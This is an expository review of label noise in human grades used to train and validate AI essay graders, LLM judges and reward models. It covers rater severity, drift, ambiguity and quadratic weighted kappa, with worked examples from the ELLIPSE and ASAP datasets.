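# Label noise in AI grading of open-ended responses: grader disagreement, ambiguity and overlapping criteria

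## How human grades become training labels

An AI grader is a model that grades open-ended responses, such as school essays, short exam answers, or text written by another model. Developers train most AI graders on grades that people have already given, or check them against such grades. Those people often disagree. Two trained teachers with the same instructions can give one essay a 3 and a 4, but the training set usually keeps a single number, called the label. Label noise is any difference between the label and the grade the response should have under the stated target. In most research on essay scoring, that target is the average grade that all qualified raters would give. Raters can be people or language models, but in this section they are people.

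### From essay to label

ELLIPSE is a public collection of essays by English learners in US schools. *The English Language Learner Insight, Proficiency and Skills Evaluation (ELLIPSE) Corpus*, by Crossley, Tian and colleagues, describes each step between the student and the published score. Students in grades 8 to 12 have 25 to 30 minutes to type an essay for a state writing test. Two raters, who know nothing about the student, each grade the essay from 1 to 5 using a rubric, a written description of the criteria and score levels.

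Suppose one rater gives an essay a 3 for grammar and the other gives it a 4. Under the project's rules, raters discuss an essay, and may change their grades, only when their grades differ by more than one point, so these two grades stand. The published label is their average, 3.5.

During training, the model reads the essay and predicts a score, say 3.1. A common training loss is the squared error, here (3.5 − 3.1)² = 0.16, and training adjusts the model to minimize the average of this error over all essays. The individual human grades affect the loss only through the label, 3.5. Gaudeau (2025), in *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring*, objects to this step because an essay with grades of 2, 3 and 4 gets the same label and the same weight in training as an essay with three 3s, although the second essay's label deserves much more confidence.

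The ELLIPSE raters gave each essay seven grades. The grade for overall proficiency is a holistic score, one number for the whole text. The other six are trait scores, for cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions (spelling and punctuation). Trait scores are more useful to a student who wants to know what to fix, but they are harder to produce, and Gaudeau cites earlier research that found them especially affected by raters' habits.

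### What the labels are for

The oldest use of the labels is to train a scoring model. Zopluoglu and Tindal (2023), in *Automated Essay Scoring*, used two pretrained language models to convert each of the 6,482 ELLIPSE essays into 1,536 numbers, then fitted a regression from those numbers to the labels on 80% of the essays. On the remaining essays, the predictions correlated with the trait labels at 0.69 to 0.74 and with the overall label at 0.79. When they applied the same models to essays from a classroom writing platform, the average correlation with the teachers' grades was only 0.49. The platform used different prompts and rubrics, and each essay was usually graded by one teacher without formal training in the rubric, so the drop reflects both a different scoring target and noisier grades.

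Developers also use human labels to validate or tune an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade responses, usually against a rubric. They compare the judge's grades with people's grades and rewrite the prompt, or train the model further, until the two agree well enough. A wrong label does harm even without training, because it makes a correct grade from the judge count as a mistake.

Reward models are trained on labels from people who judge a language model's outputs, often by choosing the better of two. The reward model learns to predict those judgments, and its scores then guide the language model's own training. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) compares these raters with those at large testing companies. The companies keep very large pools of experienced, well-trained raters, so one unusual rater has little effect.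 AI developers often hire through crowdsourcing sites or for short projects, and in a small pool a few unusual raters can shift the labels noticeably.

### True score and error

Classical test theory, the oldest statistical account of test scores, splits every grade into two parts. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, applies it to essay labels:

Xᵢⱼ = Tᵢ + εᵢⱼ

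Here Xᵢⱼ is the grade that rater j gives response i, Tᵢ is the response's true score and εᵢⱼ is the error. The errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the true score, and two raters' errors on the same response are uncorrelated with each other. If both raters' errors also have the same variance, the average of their two grades has half the error variance of a single grade, which raises the label's reliability (the share of the variance in scores that is due to true scores).

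The same assumptions explain why training on noisy labels can work. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the expected label for a given essay, which equals the true score if the errors average to zero. With enough essays, a model can therefore learn to predict scores more accurately than the individual labels it was trained on.

The true score Tᵢ is an average over a population of raters, so it includes any bias they all share. If everyone in that population overrates long essays, the true scores of long essays are too high, and adding raters from the same population will not expose the error. Uto instead counts a shared bias as a violation of the assumption that errors are uncorrelated, but on either view averaging does not remove it. Because the true score is a single number, it also doesn't show disagreement among raters. If half of all raters would grade a response 2 and the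 other half 4, its true score is 3, a grade none of them would give.

### Slips, habits and ambiguity

The error term covers at least three different things.

Raters make random errors when they are tired, misread a response or are careless. Near the end of a long session, a rater might overlook the last paragraph of an essay and give a 2 to work that they would have given a 3 the next morning.

Raters have systematic habits that persist from essay to essay. One rater treats every spelling mistake as serious and grades about a point lower than colleagues do. Another almost never uses the top or bottom of the scale. Training reduces these habits but does not eliminate them. After training, the 26 ELLIPSE raters still fell into 13 statistically distinct levels of severity.

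Real ambiguity comes from the response and the rubric. For example, a student may argue well in sentences full of grammatical errors, and the rubric for the overall score may not specify how much the good argument makes up for the errors. One careful rater may give a 4 and another a 2, and both can defend the grade. Gaudeau argues that such disagreement is unavoidable because no rubric can cover everything students write, and compares grading to part-of-speech labeling, a much more rule-bound task in which annotators can still reasonably class a possessive pronoun as a determiner or as a pronoun.

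These kinds of disagreement need different remedies. Slips cancel out as more people grade the same response. Researchers can estimate a rater's habit from that rater's other grades and subtract it. When a response is ambiguous, there may be no error to remove. More raters then give a better picture of how opinion divides, and a label that reports only a single middle value misrepresents that division.

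A pair of grades such as a 3 and a 4 on one essay looks the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, a researcher needs repeat grades from the same rater, a record of who graded what, or many raters on one response. Many public datasets have only two anonymous grades per response. A severe rater adds scatter to the labels if raters receive essays at random, but biases the labels against a school if that rater grades all of the school's essays.

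### Quadratic weighted kappa

Researchers usually report agreement between two sets of grades as quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance, and it penalizes disagreements by the square of their size:

QWK = 1 − [Σ w(a,b) · O(a,b)] / [Σ w(a,b) · E(a,b)], with w(a,b) = (a − b)²

The sums run over all pairs of grades. O(a,b) is the number of responses to which the first rater gave grade a and the second gave grade b. E(a,b) is the number expected if each rater's grades were randomly reassigned among the responses. It equals the first rater's total for a times the second rater's total for b, divided by the number of responses. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Some authors divide the weights by the square of the scale's length, but this factor cancels and doesn't change the result.

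Take 20 invented essays that two raters graded 2, 3 or 4:

| | Rater B: 2 | Rater B: 3 | Rater B: 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: 2** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **Rater A: 3** | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| **Rater A: 4** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Total** | 5 | 9 | 6 | 20 |

The raters agree on 14 essays, which add nothing to the upper sum. They differ by one point on five essays, which add 5 × 1, and by two points on one essay, which adds 1 × 4, so the upper sum is 9. For the lower sum, the expected counts in the four cells one point apart are 2.7, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.7, which total 9.8. The expected counts in the two cells two points apart are 1.8 and 1.5, which total 3.3, or 13.2 after multiplying by the weight of 4. The lower sum is therefore 23.0, and QWK = 1 − 9/23 = 0.61. Cohen's kappa, the older version that treats all disagreements alike, is 0.54 for the same table.

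Because QWK squares the gap between two grades, a single large disagreement can lower it a lot. If rater B had given a 3 instead of a 4 to the one essay with a two-point gap, QWK would be 0.73, with exact agreement still at 70%. Consistent severity also lowers QWK considerably. A rater who graded each of these essays exactly one point below rater A would rank them in the same order but have a QWK of only 0.55.

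Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) also depends on how widely the grades are spread. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish examined ratings of machine-written news summaries that OpenAI had collected on a 7-point scale. For factual accuracy, two raters gave the same grade 68.5% of the time, yet QWK was only 0.50. For coherence it was 0.31. Most raters gave many 7s, so they would often have agreed by chance. Albatarni and Elsayed found in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* that QWK can be unstable or misleading depending on the size of the dataset, the balance of grades and the length of the scale. It has nevertheless been the standard measure in essay scoring for over two decades.

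### ASAP and ELLIPSE

Much of the evidence on label noise in essay scoring comes from two datasets. ASAP, the Automated Student Assessment Prize, began as a 2012 competition sponsored by the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. It has eight prompts from six US states, two raters per essay, and between 723 and 1,805 publicly available essays per prompt. The scoring scales have between 4 and 61 levels. Prompts 3 to 6 call for a short answer about a text the student has just read, and their rubrics reward understanding of the text, not quality of writing.

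ASAP's rules for combining grades vary from prompt to prompt, and some add further noise. In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, Perelman (2024) checked the rules against the data and found that the label is the sum of the two grades for prompts 1 and 7, the first rater's grade alone for prompt 2, and the higher of the two grades for prompts 3 to 6.

Perelman gives the example of an essay whose true score is 3.4. Raters have to choose whole numbers, so the likely pairs of grades are 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, or 4 and 4. If the label is the higher grade, three of those four pairs produce a 4. Suppose each rater independently gives a 4 with probability 0.4 and otherwise a 3, which makes the average grade 3.4. The higher grade is then a 4 in 64% of cases, and the label averages 3.64. The inflation also appears in the competition's test data. On prompt 5, the two raters' mean grades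 were 2.31 and 2.35, and the mean label was 2.51. On prompt 1, which uses the sum, the label's mean matched the raters' almost exactly.

Uto avoids the problem by rebuilding the labels, using the mean of the two grades for prompts 2 to 6 and their sum for the other prompts. Two studies that report results on ASAP may therefore have used different labels.

ELLIPSE has a more uniform design. Its 26 raters came from one university, 24 of them from applied linguistics, and all had taught English as a second language, so its true scores reflect a fairly narrow population of graders. They trained until they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. On the 8,890 essays they then graded, kappa before any discussion ranged from 0.52 for vocabulary to 0.60 for the overall score. Crossley and colleagues then removed 2,408 essays, more than a quarter, because their grades fitted a statistical model of the raters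 poorly, which left the 6,482 essays in the public corpus. This filter cannot separate careless grading from essays that are hard to grade, so the corpus probably contains fewer ambiguous essays than a real examination would.

Uto calculated a QWK between the two human raters of 0.63 to 0.85 on the ASAP prompts and 0.47 to 0.52 on the ELLIPSE traits. An AI grader's agreement with the labels can exceed these figures, because an averaged label contains less error than either rater's grade. The ELLIPSE values are lower than those Crossley and colleagues reported for the unfiltered set, which is surprising because quadratic weights usually raise kappa, as they did in the table above, and the filter had already removed many of the worst-fitting essays. Agreement may be lower on ELLIPSE than on ASAP partly because ELLIPSE labels cluster around 3, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.7 on a five-point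 scale. The length of the scale does not explain the gap, because within ASAP, agreement is highest on prompt 4, which has four score levels, and lowest on prompt 8, which has the longest scale.

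## How individual raters distort grades

The earliest study of grading known to Brookhart and colleagues (2016), in *A Century of Grading Research*, is an 1888 paper by the economist Francis Edgeworth. In its 1890 sequel, *Problems in Probabilities*, Edgeworth analyzed the marks that two examiners gave to the same 400 English compositions. The average mark was 227, and the typical gap between the two examiners (the root mean square difference) was 67. One examiner's marks were about 20 higher on average. Without that constant difference, the typical gap was still √(67² − 20²) ≈ 64, or 28% of the average mark. This difference in severity therefore accounted for only about 9% of the squared disagreement, and the rest varied from one composition to the next.

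Edgeworth also defined a "true mark", which is essentially the modern true score. He reported that when a teacher regraded forty geometry papers after some weeks, her new marks differed from her earlier ones by about 12%, so some of the disagreement comes from inconsistency within a single rater.

In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent two English papers to 200 American teachers. *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011) reports that grades for the same paper differed by as much as 35 or 40 points out of 100, and that 22 teachers failed a paper the student's own teacher had passed. Starch and Elliott expected more consistency in mathematics but found even less. They suggested, according to Meadows and Billington, that some teachers had penalized untidy work and others had ignored it. Brimi repeated the English experiment with 73 teachers from one school district,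 all trained in the same set of writing traits, and their grades for one paper ran from 50 to 96. This was a weak test of training, because the teachers chose how many points each trait was worth. The student's paper also argued against legal abortion, so teachers' opinions on the subject may have influenced the grades.

Diederich, French and Carlton ran the largest of the early experiments, reported in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961). They asked 53 readers, including English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives, to grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale, and deliberately let the readers choose their own standards. Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven different grades. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. More than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to one reader, and most of the systematic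 differences came from five "schools of thought" about what makes writing good.

### Five effects on the same ten essays

The invented examples below show how different rater effects change the grades given to the same ten essays. The scale runs from 1 to 7, the true scores are whole numbers for simplicity, and the essays are listed in the order each rater grades them.

| Essay | True score | Severe | Central | Inconsistent | Drifting | Influenced by previous grade |
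|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| **Mean** | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| **Standard deviation** | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.89 | 1.73 | 1.50 | 0.83 |
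| **Correlation with true score** | | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| **QWK with true score** | | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The severe rater grades every essay one point too low. The essays stay in the correct order, and adding one point to each grade restores all ten true scores. The inconsistent rater is also wrong by one point on every essay, but grades five too high and five too low, with no pattern that would allow a correction. Both raters have a QWK of 0.80, so QWK alone cannot distinguish a correctable bias from random error.

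The central rater uses only 3, 4 and 5. The best essays lose a point and the worst gain one, which leaves the mean unchanged, so a supervisor who compares raters' averages will miss the problem. Essays that deserve a 2 receive the same 3 as essays that deserve a 3, and no later adjustment to the grades can separate them.

The drifting rater is accurate on the first five essays and one point too severe on the last five. The mean true score is 4.0 in both halves, but the rater's average drops from 4.0 to 3.0. Adding half a point to every score to correct for the rater's average severity would leave the first five scores half a point too high and the last five half a point too low.

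The last rater moves a grade one point toward the previous grade whenever the essay's true score is at least two points from that previous grade. Essays 4 and 7 both deserve a 5, but essay 4 gets a 4 because it comes after a 3, while essay 7 comes after a 5 and gets a 5. This column differs from the central rater's in only one grade, so a researcher who doesn't know the grading order could easily mistake one effect for the other.

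### How much severity matters

*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) analyzed one English writing task from a 2011 university entrance examination in a Chinese province. Over five days, 88 experienced raters gave 146,727 grades to 67,500 short essays on a 20-point scale. At least two raters graded each essay, and a computer system distributed the essays at random.

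The researchers used a cross-classified model, which treats each grade as belonging both to an essay and to a rater, since neither is nested inside the other. In its simplest form the model is:

grade = overall mean + essay effect + rater effect + residual

Differences between essays accounted for 51.9% of the variance in grades, and differences in rater severity accounted for 1.6%. The remaining 46.5% was residual, which combines random error with individual raters' reactions to particular essays. These shares imply a correlation of about 0.52 between two raters' grades for the same essay. Removing all differences in severity would raise it only to 0.53.

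Individual raters can differ widely even when rater differences account for a small share of the variance in grades. The most severe rater in this group gave an average grade of 7.71, and the most lenient gave 10.22. Raters graded an average of about 1,700 randomly assigned essays each, so luck in the assignment explains little of that gap. A student near a cutoff could gain or lose a place because of who graded the essay.

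Severity had larger consequences in TestDaF, a test of German as a foreign language that foreign students take to enter German universities. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) analyzed 1,359 essays, each graded on three criteria by two of 29 raters. All the raters were specialists whom the testing institute had trained, licensed and monitored. The most lenient and most severe raters differed by an estimated 4.26 logits (units of log-odds). For the same essay, the odds of getting the higher of two adjacent grades were therefore about 70 times greater with the most lenient rater than with the most severe (e^4.26 ≈ 71).

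Eckes then calculated what each examinee would have received from raters of average severity. In the writing section, 13.5% of examinees would have moved to a different proficiency level, 140 of them down and 43 up. One examinee, graded by the most severe rater in the group and another rater of above-average severity, would have moved up to the highest level. Another, graded by two very lenient raters, would have dropped below that level. Later sections describe how statistical models make this kind of adjustment.

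Higher estimates of rater effects often include more than severity. Eckes cites a 1999 meta-analysis of 79 studies by Hoyt and Kerns, in which raters accounted for an average of 37% of the variance in ratings. That figure includes both raters' general severity and their tendency to favor or penalize particular people. In the Chinese data, a rater's particular reaction to one essay is part of the residual, so the 1.6% and the 37% measure different things. The meta-analysis also covered many kinds of rating besides essays.

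### Centrality and inconsistency among trained raters

About a quarter of the writing raters in Eckes's study gave grades that varied less than the statistical model predicted. Eckes interpreted this as a sign of centrality or halo, the influence of an overall impression on separate trait scores. The effect was mild, since none of these raters fell outside the looser limits that some researchers use.

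No writing rater was erratic enough to exceed even the strict limit for unpredictable grading. Most raters applied a stable standard, but that standard differed from rater to rater. In 38% of the combinations of rater and criterion, the rater was also significantly more severe or more lenient than their overall severity would predict, so a single severity figure for each rater would miss these differences.

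### Drift and the influence of earlier essays

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) provides some of the best evidence on drift. Palermo, of the scoring company Measurement Incorporated, used records from an English assessment that about 1.7 million students in 11 US states and territories took in 2017. The tasks were short pieces of writing and research questions, graded from 0 to 2. During normal grading, the scoring system gave raters some responses that experts had already graded, without telling them which ones. Palermo compared 644,670 grades that 1,329 raters gave these responses with the experts' grades.

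Because the experts' grades were fixed, a change in a rater's error could not come from a change in the students. The raters as a group became neither more nor less accurate over time, but individual raters improved or got worse at different rates, and their accuracy varied considerably from day to day. Palermo measured the size of each error but not its direction, so a rater who shifted from half a point too lenient to half a point too severe would appear unchanged.

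A change in standards between one year's raters and the next requires a different check. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (Center for Assessment, 2020) describes the usual one. A new group of raters regrades a representative sample of the earlier responses, and the difference between the two groups' average grades on that sample is the drift. The testing program can then adjust the new scores by that amount. This makes the two years' scores comparable but doesn't establish which group was right.

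Preceding essays can influence a grade in either direction. In a contrast effect, an average essay looks better after a poor one, while in assimilation, the next grade moves toward the grades just given. Early experiments mostly found contrast. In one, college students gave the same mediocre essays higher grades after poor essays than after good ones. Zhao and colleagues point out that most of these experiments used inexperienced, untrained raters who graded only a few essays.

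In the Chinese examination they found assimilation. For each grade, they calculated what proportion of the rater's previous nine grades had been high (16 or more out of 20), and they took account of the student's scores on the rest of the English test. An essay that followed nine high grades received 1.79 points more than an equivalent essay that followed none, or about 40% of a standard deviation. Nine high grades in a row were very rare. More commonly, four of the previous nine grades were high rather than one, and this difference raised the grade by 0.59 points.

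The effect ranged from 0.06 to 4.52 points across the 88 raters for the extreme comparison, and seven raters showed no clear effect. The effect was weaker among more experienced raters, lenient raters and those whose grades less often differed enough from a colleague's to require a third rater. Some of the apparent assimilation could be short-term drift, because a rater who becomes lenient for an hour will give successive essays high grades even if no essay affects how the next is graded.

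The direction of the effect is not settled for professional raters either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Attali that found assimilation in a large standardized test, with a smaller effect when more time passed between essays. They also cite a study of the US medical licensing examination that used a method similar to theirs and found contrast. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tired raters who work quickly through very similar essays may be more prone to assimilation, but they could not test this because their data came from a single examination.

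### What predicts a rater's accuracy

Raters in Palermo's study missed the expert grade by one point on about one in seven responses, on average. Differences among responses explained 22% of the variance in the size of these errors, while differences among raters explained only 2.9% and differences among scoring teams 0.7%. Most of the rest was unexplained variation, including some raters' difficulty with particular responses. The 2.9% does not measure how much raters differ in severity, because a rater who is always half a point too high and one who is always half a point too low have errors of the same size.

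Palermo found that responses with sophisticated vocabulary, varied sentence structure, many time connectives or closely linked sentences were harder to grade accurately, while responses with a wider range of words were easier. These text features, together with the type of task and the students' grade level, explained only 13% of the differences in grading accuracy among responses. Raters made larger errors on writing tasks than on research tasks, perhaps because the writing tasks had generic rubrics, while each research task had a rubric that listed the content a good answer needed.

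Raters' experience, education and current work as a teacher did not predict their accuracy, and raters at home did as well as those at a scoring center. Evening raters made slightly larger errors than daytime raters, by 0.012 points on average, which Palermo suggests may be due to fatigue and the shorter evening shift. Performance on the qualifying test predicted accuracy better than a rater's background did. Raters who had been two points off on any qualifying response later made errors 0.02 points larger on average, even though they had eventually passed.

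### What training and monitoring achieve

The raters in Palermo's study learned the rubric, studied sample responses for each score, and then graded practice sets with feedback. To qualify, a rater had to match the experts' scores on at least seven of ten responses in one of two test sets, with no two-point errors in that set.

A test this short cannot screen raters very precisely. A rater who would match the experts on 60% of all responses has a 38% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right. Leaving aside the rule about two-point errors, the chance of doing so in at least one of two sets is 1 − 0.62² = 62%. Many raters below the intended standard would therefore pass and would have to be identified later through monitoring.

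In this program, expert-graded responses made up 5% of the work, and a second rater independently graded 15% of responses. Supervisors used the results to decide whose work to check more closely. Scoring programs can then retrain a rater, regrade the rater's responses or dismiss the rater, according to the Center for Assessment. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners*, a paper from the exam organization Cambridge Assessment, describes a similar check in British examinations. Senior staff sample each examiner's scripts and check whether the marks fall within a tolerated range of the lead examiner's or team leader's marks.

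These procedures probably explain much of why raters and teams differed so little in Palermo's data. But his study had no untrained comparison group, and a three-level scale limits how large errors can be. Monitoring also moves raters toward the experts' standard, including any bias the experts share.

Differences in severity can persist despite all of this, as they did in the German test. Eckes cites a study in which they lasted for three years in groups of raters. He also quotes the language-testing researcher Tim McNamara, who recommended training raters to be consistent with themselves and then adjusting scores statistically for the stable differences that remain.

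### Professional pools and annotators for AI projects

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite 2019 research in which large rater effects were not common in the big, well-trained pools that testing companies use. The Chinese data support this conclusion for average severity. The German data do not, even though the German raters were also professionals, so training and licensing alone don't guarantee similar standards.

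Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish studied 15 trained raters who graded machine-written news summaries for OpenAI. Most had a severity close to the group's average, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also showed strong centrality, a tendency to give grades near the middle of the scale. The estimates are rough because the researchers fitted a separate model for each of the 19 sources of summaries, often with few grades per rater.

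If three of 15 raters with equal workloads grade one point too low, the average label falls by 0.2 points. Three such raters in a pool of 1,329 would lower it by about 0.002 points. A larger pool reduces the effect on the average, but each response graded by a severe rater still gets a label one point too low, and the model trains on that label.

Severity estimates are also relative to the pool of raters. All the OpenAI raters except the three severe ones gave many 7s, the highest grade. Those three may have been too harsh, or may have applied the rubric correctly while most of their colleagues were too generous. Comparing the raters with one another can't show which is true, so a project needs some responses with trustworthy grades from outside the pool, such as the expert-graded responses that testing companies mix into their raters' work.

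## Ambiguity: when more than one grade is defensible

When more than one grade is defensible, two equally severe raters can disagree about a response without either making a mistake. This ambiguity can come from the response, the rubric or the task.

A response may contain a sentence with two readings, or get half of an explanation right. A rubric may use vague words such as "adequate", leave the boundary between two levels undefined, or list several criteria without stating how much each counts. A task may leave out something that the student or the rater needs to know. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) gives an example from AI safety. Many datasets pair a user's request with a model's reply but allow only one label for the pair, so some raters judge the reply and others judge the whole exchange.

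*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes two forms of unclear wording. Some words have several separate meanings, such as "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Others have one meaning but no sharp boundary, such as "tall". A rubric that asks for "sufficient evidence" has both problems. "Evidence" could mean quotations from a text or facts from the student's own knowledge, and even after the rubric's author chooses one, raters can differ over how much is sufficient.

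### One short answer, two grades

In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) studied Israeli high-school students' answers to two biology questions. One question describes a man with few red blood cells who feels weak and has difficulty exercising, and asks the student to explain how the shortage makes exercise difficult. The rubric has ten yes/no criteria, one of which is whether the student mentions a change in the rate or amount of energy production.

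Suppose a student writes, "Less oxygen reaches his muscles, so he has less energy and gets tired quickly." Rater A awards the point for energy production, reasoning that the student has linked less oxygen to less energy, and that a body with less energy for lack of oxygen must be producing less. Rater B withholds the point because "he has less energy" in everyday speech just means that he feels tired, which is already stated in the question, and the student never mentions that anything produces energy.

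The disagreement begins with the student's phrase, which has both a biological and an everyday meaning. A follow-up question to the student would resolve this ambiguity. The rubric doesn't settle the disagreement because the criterion doesn't specify whether an implied mention counts, which an extra scoring rule would fix. The question also contributes because it doesn't make clear that students should describe what happens inside cells. Rewording it would fix this.

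The two experts who graded the real answers rarely disagreed. On 130 responses they graded independently, their kappa ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 across criteria. They had first graded about 5% of the responses together, which gave them a chance to agree on how to treat phrases like this one.

### From a rater's view to a recorded grade

A recorded grade can hide the fact that its rater was undecided. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-step model of how this happens.

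1. **The reasonable grades.** Each rater has a set of grades that they would consistently endorse after careful reading. For a yes/no criterion the possible sets are "only yes", "only no" and "both". The vector θ* gives the share of raters who hold each set.
2. **Slips.** A rater may overlook a grade that they would normally accept, or accept one that they would normally reject. The matrix E gives the probability of each such change.
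3. **The forced choice.** Most grading forms accept only one grade, so a rater who finds both answers reasonable has to pick one. The matrix F gives the probability of each pick.

Together these steps produce O, the share of raters who record each grade:

O = F(Eθ*)

An ordinary dataset contains only an estimate of O. If 30% of raters find both answers reasonable and choose between them at random, half of them appear in the data as firm supporters of "yes" and half as firm supporters of "no".

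The table below adapts an example from the paper to the biology criterion. It shows three groups of 100 raters who make no slips.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds only "yes" reasonable | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Finds only "no" reasonable | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Finds both reasonable | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Answer given by those who find both reasonable | no | yes | yes |
| **Recorded "yes" / "no"** | **40 / 60** | **40 / 60** | **50 / 50** |
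| Would accept "yes" | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Would accept "no" | 60 | 100 | 60 |

Groups 1 and 2 have identical records but very different views. If the student loses the point, 40 raters in group 1 would call that wrong, while nobody in group 2 would object. Group 3 has the same views as group 1, but its records differ because its undecided raters lean the other way.

Now suppose group 1 consists of human raters, and groups 2 and 3 are the answers of two LLM judges, each asked the same question 100 times. A developer who compares recorded answers will choose the group 2 judge, because it matches the human raters perfectly. But the group 3 judge is better if the developer compares the share of each group that would accept each answer. Its squared error is zero, while the group 2 judge's is (0.5 − 0.4)² + (0.6 − 1.0)² = 0.17.

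More data of the same kind would not help the developer. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no slips, forced choices reveal their underlying views only if the form has an option for every possible set of reasonable answers. A yes/no form would need a "maybe", with an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. This is impractical for longer scales, because a scale with k levels has 2ᵏ − 1 possible sets, which is 3 for a yes/no criterion and 31 for a five-point scale.

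### The effect on which judge is selected

Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences on 11 rating tasks covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. In the final version of the paper, they compared nine commercial language models as judges, measuring how well each judge's ratings worked for filtering out unwanted content and for estimating how common a property is. Judges selected by their agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with the full sets of reasonable ratings.

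Much of the problem arose because the language models resolved undecided cases differently. A judge that usually answers "no" when both answers are reasonable looks more accurate if the human raters usually do the same, and less accurate if they don't.

The 31% figure is a maximum, and it depends on an assumption about which other ratings the human raters would have accepted. The researchers could not observe this because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They tried a range of assumptions, guided by how the language models behaved when asked both for one rating and for all reasonable ratings. The experiment shows that the standard method can choose a poor judge, but not how often it does so in practice.

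In a separate simulation, slips affected the ranking of judges less than forced choices did. A slip in the human grades affects the comparison for every judge, while a forced choice can favor one judge over another. Slips mattered more when researchers used the human grades directly to estimate how many responses had a given property, especially if the slips tended toward one answer.

The model also assumes that all raters who find the same grades reasonable are equally likely to choose each of them. The evidence on severity makes this doubtful, because a severe rater will probably pick the lower of two defensible grades more often than a lenient rater would. Some apparent severity may therefore be a habit of choosing the lower grade in ambiguous cases.

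### Where disagreement concentrates

Partly correct answers seem the most likely to divide raters, because they contain something to reward and something to penalize. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents that edit PowerPoint files, scores each task as no progress, some progress, significant progress or perfect completion. In one common type of disagreement, the human evaluator and the automated scorer agreed that the agent had done part of the task but disagreed about whether the progress was "some" (a score of 0.33) or "significant" (0.67).

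In the biology study, Gurin Schleifer and colleagues took one expert's grades as the standard and counted how many of the ten criteria every other grader marked differently. GPT models that had seen only a few graded examples matched the expert well on very good and very poor answers, but on answers with four to seven criteria correct, they differed from the expert on more than two criteria in 47 of 48 comparisons. Models trained on 669 students' graded answers did better in this range, with an average difference of at most 1.5 criteria.

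The second human expert differed from the first on only 0.20 criteria per answer for one question and 0.29 for the other, with no clear increase for mid-quality answers. If those answers were inherently ambiguous, the two experts should have disagreed about them more often. The AI graders' errors on them more likely came from not having learned how the experts applied the criteria. This conclusion is based on two questions, a rubric of narrow yes/no decisions, and two experts who had worked together. The result may well be different for holistic essay grades, which require a rater to balance strengths against weaknesses.

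Disagreement also varies with the type of criterion. *Autorubric* (2026) sorted 2,793 judgments by keywords in the criteria. Disagreement was 27.9% for criteria that called for critical analysis, such as an assessment of strengths and limitations, compared with about 21.5% overall. It was lowest, at 14 to 15%, for criteria with keywords related to listing items or depth. Criteria with a numerical threshold had the highest rate, 36.7%, but that figure is based on only 30 judgments.

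Raters usually agree more on yes/no decisions than on finer scales. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, had two people independently assess answers from a language model. The two raters' kappa was 0.68 on a yes/no judgment and 0.54 on a five-level scale. The sample was small and the study was not about grading, but the difference is in the expected direction, because each additional level adds a boundary that raters can disagree about.

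A yes/no scale can raise agreement between raters without bringing their opinions any closer. If one rater would give an essay 4 out of 5 and another would give it 5, a pass/fail scale records two passes. When the pass mark falls between the two scores, the same small difference becomes the largest disagreement the scale allows. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that rubrics with only two levels largely guaranteed the agreement among six language models used as judges on one set of questions.

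### Regrading and asking for reasons

Having the same rater grade a response again, without seeing the first grade and after enough time to forget it, shows whether the rater's judgment is stable. If rater A again awards the energy point and rater B again withholds it, a slip is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Rater B could still be stricter in general, but would then also be stricter on other criteria and other answers. If the two raters differ only on answers that contain phrases like "less energy", they probably interpret the criterion differently.

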